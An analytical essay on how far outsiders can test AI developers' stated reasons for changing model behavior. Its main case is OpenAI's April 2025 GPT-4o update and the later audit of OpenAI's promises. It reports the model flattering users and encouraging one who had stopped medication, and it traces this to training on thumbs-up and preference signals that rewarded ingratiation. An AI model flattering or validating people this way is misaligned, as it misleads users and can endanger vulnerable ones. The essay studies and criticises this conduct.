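# Testing AI developers' stated reasons for changing how their models behave

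## What a stated reason claims, and what an outsider can see

Suppose a company says it shortened its chatbot's answers because users prefer short ones. Short answers also cost less to produce, so it is hard for anyone outside the company to tell which reason decided the change. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. Developers keep changing how these models behave long after release. A model may become warmer, more willing to talk about elections, or quicker and less thorough, sometimes from one day to the next. Developers often publish their reasons in changelogs, rulebooks for the model's behavior, staff posts, and postmortems, which are published accounts of what went wrong with a product, why, and what will change. Users, journalists and regulators rely on these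 explanations because they rarely see how the decisions are made.

### Stated and operative reasons

A *stated reason* is the reason a developer publishes for a change. The *operative reason* is the consideration that led to the decision, without which the decision would have been different. A stated reason is *sincere* if the speaker believes it is the operative one, and a *pretext* if the speaker knows it is not. A *post-hoc rationalization* is a reason someone constructs after the decision, whether or not they believe it.

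The company with the short answers could give a reason that is sincere but false. Suppose its head of product ran a trial, saw that users rated short answers higher, and wrote the announcement in good faith. She did not know that the finance department had already capped the computing budget, so the engineers would have shortened the answers whatever her trial showed. Suppose instead that the company would have left the answers alone if users had disliked the short ones, or if the change had saved no money. User preference was then an operative reason and the announcement is true, but it omits the savings, which were also necessary for the change.

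The definition gives an awkward result when either of two considerations would have been enough on its own. Removing one would not change the decision, so under the test neither was operative. This probably happens fairly often in company decisions. In such cases, an outsider can say at most that the two considerations together led to the decision and that the announcement named the more presentable one.

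The company could also be wrong about its users. It may have misread its trial, and users may in fact dislike short answers. Its stated reason can still be the real one if the company mistakenly believed that users liked short answers, acted on that belief, and reported it truthfully.

### Whose reason it is

This is easier to apply to one person than to a company, where an engineer, a finance director and a lawyer may back the same change for three different reasons. Legal scholars have argued over the same difficulty with legislatures. In *Inside Congress's Mind*, Manning (2015) finds that several rival schools of legal thought share the premise that a complex body with many members has no subjective intention about the hard questions that end up in court. If that holds for Congress, it might seem to hold for OpenAI.

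Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, gives a reason to resist the comparison. He agrees that legislative intent is a fiction, but he argues that this is because Congress lacks a corporation's structure of delegation, not because it has many members. On that view, a company can have intentions because it delegates particular decisions to particular people, and the practical question is who could have stopped a change and what would have led them to do so.

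A company's reason for a change may not be the reason it has agreed to give. Some philosophers, however, treat a group's belief as roughly whatever the group has agreed to say. Oxford University Press, on its blog, gives the standard kind of example, a philosophy department whose members agree to let a view about the best applicant stand as the department's own although none of them holds it. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects, in an abstract for the University of Kent's *94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society*, that if members can adopt a group belief at will, then a group that lies counts as believing its lie. The objection looks decisive for companies, because if a company's reason were whatever it had agreed to say, no announcement that management had approved could be a pretext.

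Even one person with full authority and no wish to deceive can get her own reason wrong. The classic evidence comes from two psychologists, Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Under the guise of a consumer survey, they had interviewers ask 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The four pairs were identical. People nonetheless preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, and when the interviewer asked why, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked outright whether position might have played a part, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. (Nisbett and Wilson came on the effect by accident. They had been trying, without success, to influence people with the smell of the garments.)

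In another of their studies, 81 students memorized word pairs, some of which the experimenters had chosen to steer later answers. The pair "ocean-moon", for instance, was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the words had probably had an effect.

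Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain a choice by naming something that would plausibly produce it, not by looking inward and observing the cause. Their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be both noticeable and plausible. The studies have weaknesses, several of which the two psychologists concede. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position merely to avoid looking silly. There was also little follow-up. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) could find no research program that continued the work, although it was widely cited. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) rejects the usual conclusion drawn from the stockings study, arguing that the shoppers failed to identify the causes of their decision process,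 which is different from failing to observe the process. This may be a good defense of introspection, but it does little to support a company's explanation, because a stated reason is supposed to give the cause of a decision.

Choosing stockings takes seconds, while a product decision can take weeks and leave memos and test results, so someone writing a postmortem can check her memory against them. But "users preferred it" is a plausible cause of almost any product change, and someone who already has a plausible cause has little motive to search the files for an embarrassing one.

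### How developers change a model, and how much of it shows

The deepest changes come from training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. Engineers first train a model on examples of good answers. They then give it prompts, score its answers, and adjust it to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The scores are *reward signals*. One may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users clicked the thumbs-up button. The weight that engineers give to each signal shapes the resulting model. Before a release, OpenAI also runs *A/B tests*, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their behavior with that of the rest.

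Other changes leave the trained model as it is. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model ahead of the user's messages. A developer can rewrite it in an evening, as OpenAI did in April 2025 to make a version of its GPT-4o model flatter users less. A developer can also change a default setting. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time that one of its models spent thinking before it answered. In a *ChatGPT release notes* entry dated 4 February, 25 days after the change, OpenAI said it had seen that users "prefer faster responses". It also said that it had meant to lower only the Standard and Light settings and had lowered the Extended setting, which is for longer thinking, by mistake.

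OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, published with the model in August 2025, describes a router that decides whether a fast model or a slower "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length, should answer. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals such as how often users switch models themselves. In September 2025, the company also began testing a router for emotional conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a post reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison that the switch happens message by message and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that users who do not ask get no notice.

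Outsiders see very little of this directly. They know only what a developer chooses to tell them about reward signals. System prompts are partly public. Anthropic publishes one version of its core prompt on its *System prompts* page, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but does not publish the others. When OpenAI changed a system prompt in January 2026 to make a model more conversational, it described the intended effect in its *Model Release Notes* but did not include the new wording.

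In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) systematically checked what nine developers disclose, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They call a change a *silent update* if it materially affects what users experience and the developer does not publicly disclose it. Eight of the nine keep public release notes, but the notes cover launches and prices far more consistently than changes to the behavior of existing models, and only two developers flag changes that bear on safety. None of the seven developers whose chatbots the researchers could score discloses which exact model version is serving users at a given time. A model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Abraham and Bucknall did not measure changes to system prompts or routing because outsiders cannot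 inspect the prompts in use and no developer in the sample reports the route a request took.

That leaves behavior, which anyone can test by asking a chatbot the same hundred questions in March and again in April and comparing the answers. However, six of the nine developers have terms of service that forbid such benchmarking or could plausibly be read to forbid it. The comparison can show that something changed, but Abraham and Bucknall say that when a model runs only on the developer's own servers, an outsider cannot directly tell a change in the model from a change in the layers around it. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the title phrase to mean that a user cannot explain why the same input now produces a different output. They think publishing more does not automatically solve this, because people also need the information in a form they have the time and expertise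 to use.

### Four claims in one explanation

A developer that explains a change usually makes four claims: what happened, what caused it technically, why the company made the decision it did, and what it will do differently. Each claim needs different evidence, and a reader who has confirmed one can easily accept the others without evidence.

What happened is the easiest to check, since many users saw it themselves. A technical cause is harder, but code and logs exist, and an auditor with access could rerun the faulty version. Promises about the future can be checked later, if someone goes back to see whether the company kept them. The claim about why the company decided as it did is the hardest of the four, because the evidence is in people's memories and in documents that the company controls. An operative reason is also one without which the decision would have gone differently, and even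 an auditor with full access couldn't rerun the decision without that reason to find out.

When OpenAI partly withdrew its router, for example, it announced in its release notes on 11 December 2025 that ChatGPT would no longer automatically switch users of the free and cheapest paid plans to a reasoning model. They would get the fast model by default and could still pick the reasoning model from a menu. Any free user could confirm this change. The stated reason was "To maximize choice". The word "still" suggests that the menu option already existed. If so, the change removed an automatic service and added no new choice, although the phrase could be defended on the grounds that users now made a decision the router had been making for them.

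Other accounts soon appeared. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays reporting by the magazine WIRED. It cites a source familiar with the matter who said the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The article adds that these models are expensive to run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed free users preferred the ordinary chat.

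The four candidate reasons are choice, preference, growth and cost. OpenAI kept the router for subscribers on its more expensive plans, which helps a little in separating them. Choice explains this pattern badly, because if automatic switching takes choice away, it takes it away from those subscribers too. Cost explains it well, since free users bring in little money to pay for the extra computing. Preference is still possible, because paying users may want different things. Preference and growth are hard to separate even in principle. A user who gives up on a slow answer and does not come back both expresses a preference and lowers the daily user count, so two executives could look at the same chart and sincerely describe it in either way.

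### What a developer stands to gain

User growth and computing cost are the incentives that come up most often in product changes. Political favor is another incentive. Governments buy and regulate AI systems, so a developer may benefit when its model's answers on political subjects please whoever holds office. Reputation and legal exposure affect the explanation as much as the change. Fortune (2025) described the troubled launch of GPT-5 as "a product and trust crisis", and a company in that position benefits from describing the fault as small, technical and already fixed. A company that expects to be sued has reason not to admit that it knew of a danger.

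An incentive alone is weak evidence that a stated reason is a pretext, because nearly every change serves some incentive and incentives often conflict. *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics*, a report by the German technology publisher heise, discussed OpenAI's routing of emotional conversations alongside American lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had assisted in a teenager's suicide. A wish to save money cannot explain the routing, because sending distressed users to a slower model uses more computing. Fear of further lawsuits can explain it, but so can the reason OpenAI had already given in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, which was that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and would give people in acute distress more helpful answers.

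## OpenAI's explanation of the flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025

In late April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI published a brief explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. At the end of the year, two American newspapers published accounts from people inside the company, so outsiders can compare OpenAI's explanations with what its employees remember.

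### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. In its release notes, OpenAI said the update changed when the model saves memories, made it better at science and mathematics, and made it more proactive in "guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

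Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT's flattery. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot in which a user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet" and ChatGPT responded with enthusiastic encouragement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects worse cases, including one in which a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly.

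According to Peters's Verge report, *OpenAI undoes its glaze-heavy ChatGPT update*, someone replied to Altman's announcement of the update within ten minutes, saying the model had been feeling like a yes-man "lately". Altman soon agreed that "it glazes too much" (glazing is slang for lavish flattery) and promised a fix. On Sunday 27 April he wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

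The first explanation from OpenAI was wrong. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer there, wrote on X that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and had now found "an antidote". Willison (2025) compared the prompts from before and after the change, which a well-known hacker had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", while the new one warned it against "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase about vibes was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. McLaughlin probably believed what he wrote, and the prompts, which anyone could read, seemed to support him. Three months later Georgetown Law was still quoting his remark in its account of how the model became sycophantic.

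On 29 April, OpenAI published a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On 2 May it published a much longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Willison (2025), who had called the April post "relatively thin", was delighted with the May post and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

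### How the flattery got into the model

OpenAI wrote in the May post that it usually tests many small adjustments to a model's training separately and then combines them into one update. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal", which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

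OpenAI did not disclose what the primary signal measures or how much weight each signal carried. Some invented numbers show how a signal can lose influence without being changed itself. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs signal, because people enjoy praise, scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal makes up 80% of the total score and the thumbs signal 20%, the frank answer gets 0.72 and the flattering one 0.66, so training favors frankness. At 70% and 30%, the totals are 0.68 and 0.69, so training favors flattery even though the thumbs signal still has the smaller weight. Two or three changes could also each leave training in favor of frankness when tested alone, but shift it toward flattery when combined.

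Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on this kind of training, filled in some of what OpenAI left vague. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that the company trained a second model to predict whether a user would click thumbs up, and used the predictions as scores. That would be unusual, because such models normally learn from people's choices between two answers, while a thumbs up or down rates only one, but he sees no reason why it couldn't be done. He wonders who regularly clicks thumbs up. People click thumbs down in frustration, but he is not surprised that using thumbs up as a signal rewards ingratiating behavior, and he thinks that training on several signals will always favor whichever is easiest to raise. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, who suspected that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt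 and judges the answer, as ChatGPT users do.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests missed the problem because none of them measured sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Kelsey Piper, a writer at Vox, had guessed at much the same failure before the May post appeared. Nolan reports that Piper called it a "New Coke phenomenon", after the reformulated drink of 1985 that won taste tests but sold poorly. She reasoned that a flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison, but that users come to hate flattery when they get it in every reply. An outsider could reach the main point of OpenAI's account just from knowing how such tests work, which counts in the account's favor.

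### The employees' accounts

For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs. Most of the article's detail about the launch comes from unnamed sources.

By their account, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o that spring, each from a slightly different recipe. They chose the few that scored best for intelligence and safety and tried them on some users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. It then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". The team thought HH felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway. When users protested, the company went back to a version from late March,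 which staff called GG.

In December, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that a shift inside OpenAI toward training on user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and had also raised engagement. The method's internal name, LUPO, for "local user preference optimization", appears in a longer text of the article that the blogger Jonathan Low reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). The people who described the method are all anonymous.

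Reports from two newspapers are stronger evidence than a report from one, but some of the same employees may have talked to both, and readers can't find out. Staff who lost an argument in April also have a motive to remember their warnings as stronger than they were, particularly after the product had caused a scandal. But the Times gives the number of employees behind each of its main claims about HH, which is more than anonymous reporting often provides.

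### Which version came back

Nobody disputes that OpenAI released a flattering model, users complained, and the company withdrew it. In both of its posts, OpenAI described the replacement only as an earlier or previous version with more balanced behavior, which leaves a gap in the official account. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that when Altman complained about "the last couple of" updates, he was criticizing GG as well as HH. They report that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding.

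The Times does not attribute this passage to anyone, but OpenAI's release notes support it. They list updates to GPT-4o on 27 March and 25 April, with none in between, and on 29 April OpenAI recorded that it had reverted "the most recent update". Reverting only that update would restore the March version. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead names a version from November 2024. This may be a mix-up with the separate, dated versions that OpenAI sells to programmers. OpenAI had said in March that those versions would not get the latest improvements for some weeks.

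OpenAI's wording was accurate, since GG could be more balanced than HH and still flatter people too much. But someone who read only the two posts would conclude that the problem began on 25 April and was over by the 29th, although Altman had said publicly that it began earlier. The omission also made the postmortem easier to write, because OpenAI had to explain only one mistake instead of a trend across two consecutive updates.

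Altman's Friday remark also conflicts with OpenAI's timeline, whichever version of the model he meant. OpenAI wrote that it monitored the update for two days and that by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as expected. Yet PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass-kisser* (2025) reproduces Altman's admission about glazing with the date 25 April. If he meant the new version, he had recognized the problem two days before the company says it became clear. If he meant the model as it had been "lately", he was describing GG. The second seems likelier, because the complainant chose the word "lately" and complained soon after the announcement.

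Another mistake in the May post makes OpenAI look worse than it was. The company apologized that it "didn't proactively announce" the update because it had expected the change to be subtle. But Altman had announced it the day it was released, and BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025) quoted both his post and the release note, complaining that neither explained much. A company choosing every phrase to its own advantage probably wouldn't have apologized for failing to announce an update it had announced, so the post reads more like something several busy people wrote in a few days.

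### The older practice of training on what users like

The Times largely confirms the technical explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that on the Monday the teams reviewed the components of HH and found that in training they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This is good evidence that OpenAI published what its engineers had concluded, but weaker evidence that they were right, because the newspaper's sources and the postmortem draw on the same internal inquiry. OpenAI called its findings an "early assessment". By July, as Georgetown Law noted, the company had not released technical details of its fixes or had them independently verified.

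The Journal reported some history that OpenAI left out. ChatGPT asks users millions of times a day which of two answers to the same question they prefer. In the text that Low reposted, people who worked on GPT-4o describe how OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal. One of them explained that you train a language model to copy users' preferences, then plug it into the training algorithm and "max out the score".

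Early versions of GPT-4o that the company had trained heavily in this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena. Visitors to this public website compare two models' answers and vote for one. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. Its success led engineers to keep relying on user signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

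None of this contradicts the May post. OpenAI called the thumbs signal "additional", which implies that there were others, and a signal built from single clicks differs from one built from paired comparisons. OpenAI had also been open about the general practice. In its August 2024 release notes, it told users that it was experimenting with methods based on user feedback and had shipped an update that users "tend to prefer". In its April 2025 post, it mentioned thumbs-up data as a routine part of training. That is hard to reconcile with the later description of the signal as newly introduced, unless OpenAI had previously used the data less directly.

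The May post omits how long OpenAI had relied on users' preferences and the fact that employees had objected. The closest it comes is acknowledging that "discussions about risks related to sycophancy" had gone on for a while, which is milder than saying that employees had warned a method was unsafe. A reward signal that OpenAI first used in April also cannot explain why GG, the March version, was already flattering people, though years of training on which answers people like better could. The Journal does not trace GG's manner to LUPO specifically, so this is an inference, but it fits Altman's complaint about two updates better than the official account does. OpenAI may have correctly explained why HH was worse than GG without explaining why GG was bad.

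### What the testers noticed

OpenAI and the Times disagree most over what the company knew before the launch. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, because some of its expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Some testers had nevertheless said that the model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more specific. According to a member of Model Behavior, the team found that HH pushed too hard to prolong conversations and validated users in exaggerated terms. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

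These accounts can be reconciled, with some effort. A chat channel is not a test report, so it could be true that nobody formally flagged sycophancy in testing. The channel may have been one of the discussions that OpenAI acknowledged. The Times gives no date for the channel. The article's narrative places it before the launch, but the team could conceivably have opened it over the weekend, after users began to complain.

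It is harder to accept that the testers saw the behavior and did not recognize it, because validating people in over-the-top language is sycophancy. OpenAI describes these testers as experienced designers who have "internalized the Model Spec", its public document on how its models should behave. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler says the Model Spec has an entire section on not being sycophantic. If the channel existed before 25 April, then "wasn't explicitly flagged" is misleading, even if OpenAI can defend every word of it. Readers of the postmortem would think the company had underrated a vague unease among a few testers, when the responsible team had identified the problem by name.

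The distinction has practical consequences for OpenAI, which families of users would soon sue over harm they blamed on ChatGPT. The channel's creation date and first few messages would show whether OpenAI's sentence is a fair summary, but only OpenAI has those records.

### Why HH won

OpenAI said it launched the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". Four employees told the Times that users in the A/B test preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Coming back is also a positive signal, and OpenAI had listed "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests generally measure, so its explanation left out the rise in daily use but didn't contradict it. Still, most readers will take "positive signals" to mean that users were satisfied. A rise in daily use is also worth money to a company that needs billions of dollars from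 investors.

Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, and that the practice was controversial among colleagues who did not see why it mattered. The reporters write that by April 2025 the return rate had become an important measure for his team. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the practice by saying that people return to a product that is "useful enough to come back to". Her quoted statement does not dispute that return rates favored HH. According to the Journal's sources, staff could follow GPT-4o's effect on daily users on internal dashboards, and managers celebrated it in company meetings. One person who worked on the model called the gain from training on user signals a "wow" bump.

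It is unclear whether the return rate decided anything. OpenAI first picked HH from among several candidates, then released it despite its own team's doubts. The four employees' statements are mainly about the first decision. On the release, the Times reports only that "performance metrics won out over vibes", without saying which metrics. No employee in the article says that OpenAI would have held HH back if users had liked its answers but returned no more often than before. Both measures favored HH, so either might have been enough without the other.

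OpenAI had tried a handful of versions of the update on users, so it could presumably have released the runner-up, or asked Model Behavior to review it. Releasing the runner-up would have given up some of the gains in testing, but much less than having no update at all. The May post instead presented the dilemma as whether to withhold an update that had tested well because of a few subjective impressions. Given the alternatives, the decision to release HH looks less like a hard call between data and intuition and more like a preference for the version with the best numbers.

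It is also unclear whose preference it was. Georgetown Law asked in July who was accountable for authorizing the release. OpenAI's posts use "we" throughout, and the Times does not identify who made the final decision.

### The case for an honest mistake

The best evidence of OpenAI's good faith is that it volunteered the most damaging fact in the affair. On 2 May it disclosed that expert testers had expressed doubts and that it had overruled them, which the public had not known. The admission hurt OpenAI by supplying the headline of a press report, which ISPR's *Perils of presence* passed on to researchers, that the company "overrode concerns of expert testers". A company trying to conceal how it had made the decision would have left the testers out, as OpenAI's own post of 29 April had done. OpenAI may have confessed early only out of prudence, since dozens of employees knew about the episode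 and might have leaked it, but there is no sign that a leak was coming, and the Times published its version almost seven months later.

Most of what OpenAI disclosed has also held up. The newspapers' sources confirmed that users in the test had preferred the new version, that the team responsible for tone had misgivings, and that the training gave too much weight to what users liked. Even the promises in the May post match what insiders described. OpenAI undertook to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems of behavior block a launch and to announce even subtle changes. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the main lesson that staff drew from HH was that they urgently needed the sycophancy tests, on which work had already begun. (Anthropic had developed one in 2022.)

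Lambert made the fullest case that the flattery was unintended, attributing it to a simple error in training and evaluation. He was surprised by how many respected people in AI believed that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and had retreated only because of the backlash. He noted that long conversations cost OpenAI money, although he also thought that the company had to protect its lead in users. People who train models' behavior at the leading laboratories had told him about their priorities, and he wrote that keeping users coming back "isn't remotely on their radar".

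Lambert wrote this two days after the May post, before either newspaper had published. His sources are as anonymous as theirs, and they describe the industry in general, not the decision about HH. At OpenAI, at least, some of the people who worked on GPT-4o knew how it was affecting daily use. But his claim could be true of the trainers and the Times could still be right about the launch. Engineers can build a dozen versions of a model, aiming only for better answers. If a product team then tests those versions on users, keeps the one people return to most, and repeats this with each update, the model will get better at bringing people back even if nobody who trained it intended that. The engineers could sincerely say that they had wanted to make ChatGPT more helpful, and the product team could sincerely say that it had chosen the version users liked.

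## What became of the promises OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update

OpenAI said its GPT-4o update made the model flatter users because its testing had gaps and it trusted too much in what users liked. If the company believed this diagnosis, we would expect it to have tested and launched later models differently, so outsiders can treat its promises as predictions and check them. This check is imperfect, since a company may keep a promise only because people are watching, or break a sincere one when a competitor catches up.

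In its May 2025 post, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including those of personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to test for sycophancy before deployment, give more weight to its expert testers' impressions, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. It planned "in some cases" to let users opt in to an "alpha" phase and try a model before launch. In its April post, OpenAI had already said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback and give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

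### Testing for sycophancy

OpenAI published sycophancy scores when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, the fast model gave free users sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o did, and paying users 75% less often.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. A model trained this way learns to avoid what the grader counts as flattery, but it may still flatter people in ways the grader misses. OpenAI did not say whether the same grader produced the published results.

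Outside tests had similar results, though they measured something else. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab also found GPT-5 much improved in simulated crises, but weaker when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

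OpenAI kept adding tests. By the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its safety review before deployment covered emotional reliance and signs of psychosis or mania. In March 2026, it piloted a more realistic test for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It took recent conversations with an older model, had the new model write its own version of the last answer, and labeled the results automatically. But outsiders can't tell much about what some of these tests measure. Willison complained that the GPT-5.1 report gave "vanishingly little detail" beyond the names of its categories.

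In August 2026 OpenAI again replaced ChatGPT's default models. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.6* (2026), covers self-harm, emotional reliance, factual errors and many other topics, but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the test without publishing the result. The score for emotional reliance is a poor substitute, because a model can flatter people without making them dependent on it. In April 2025, for instance, GPT-4o told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential.

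### Blocking a launch

The public usually doesn't hear about launches a company blocks, so outsiders can judge this promise only by the launches that went ahead. The first relevant case came on 6 June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in answers flagged for their content. The problem reached users, but the case is encouraging because OpenAI acted on its own monitoring and disclosed the reversal.

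Two launches in 2026 are less encouraging. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March, did worse than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests on sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI said it had seen no increase in undesirable self-harm responses in trials with real users, and that it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the new default models in August, raised the same problem. In one test, simulated users hold long conversations with the model and try to draw out harmful answers about self-harm. The share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policy fell from 96.7% for the previous default to 90.1% for Sol, so the share of violations tripled. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant and launched the model. It again cited online experiments that showed no increase in violations, and again promised to investigate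 the disagreement, in almost the same words as five months earlier.

This is close to the situation the promise covered, where a warning from one kind of test conflicts with good results from users. OpenAI has a reasonable defense. The online experiments counted harmful answers, whereas the A/B test of April 2025 measured what people liked. The simulated conversations are also deliberately difficult, and Sol still did better on them than the version in use in May, which scored 85.2%. But OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-5 report that emotional distress is hard to measure, partly because it appears in so few conversations. An experiment can easily miss an increase in something that rare, so failing to find one is a weak reason to set aside a test designed to provoke it.

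OpenAI does sometimes allow test results to block a model. For GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, it describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". It introduced that process as one of its precautions for a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws, a very different problem from an irritating personality.

Outsiders can tell even less about how much influence expert testers now have. In December 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal article that Low reposted, executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it. This shows that staff who wanted more time could still be overruled, but not that OpenAI ignored the lesson of April, because the article doesn't mention the testers or sycophancy.

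### Announcing subtle changes

OpenAI has announced many small changes since May 2025. Ten days after the promise, it published a note about a change to GPT-4o's image-generation instructions. In 2026 it announced that one update made a model's tone "more measured and grounded" and that another reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of answers. These notes are much more informative than the August 2024 note that opened, half in jest, with "Bug fixes and performance improvements". The main known lapse came in January 2026, when OpenAI cut thinking time and didn't list the change in its notes for 25 days, but nobody can count the changes it never announced.

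OpenAI did much worse on its promise to disclose known limitations, though it started well. In June 2025 it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice might slightly reduce audio quality and occasionally produce sounds like advertisements, gibberish or background music. Three days later it listed the features that did not work with a new model, o3-pro. No other entry in its model release notes from then through May 2026 lists limitations, although several describe changes of tone much like those of April 2025. OpenAI does disclose some weaknesses elsewhere, in safety reports and launch announcements. VentureBeat noted, for example, that GPT-5.3 Instant still sounded stilted in Korean and Japanese. But the promise covered every incremental update, and most of the notes don't meet it.

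The same notes do not mention an opt-in alpha phase. The nearest equivalent is the feedback that OpenAI (2026) collected from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5, according to the model's safety report. OpenAI had described an alpha that users could choose to join, not one limited to partners it selected, though it could have run a small alpha without announcing it.

| Promise | Public evidence | Verdict |
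|---|---|---|
| Behavior problems can block a launch | OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini update in 2025, but launched GPT-5.6 Sol despite a worse self-harm result | Not checkable from outside |
| Sycophancy tests before deployment | OpenAI published scores for GPT-5, but none in its August 2026 report | Partly kept |
| Opt-in alpha phase, "in some cases" | Nearly 200 partners tried GPT-5.5 early; the notes mention no alpha | Not checkable from outside |
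| More weight for expert testers | OpenAI does not publish how it weighs their views | Not checkable from outside |
| Announcing even subtle updates | OpenAI announced many changes of tone, but a cut in thinking time 25 days late | Partly kept |
| Known limitations with each update | Two release notes list them, both from June 2025 | Broken |
| Heavy weight on long-term satisfaction (April post) | OpenAI does not disclose the weights | Not checkable from outside |
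| More control over personality (April post) | Users can choose a style and adjust ChatGPT's warmth | Kept |

The only promise OpenAI clearly kept was to give people a warmer chatbot if they asked for one. Users wanted this most, it cost OpenAI the least, and it was good for business.

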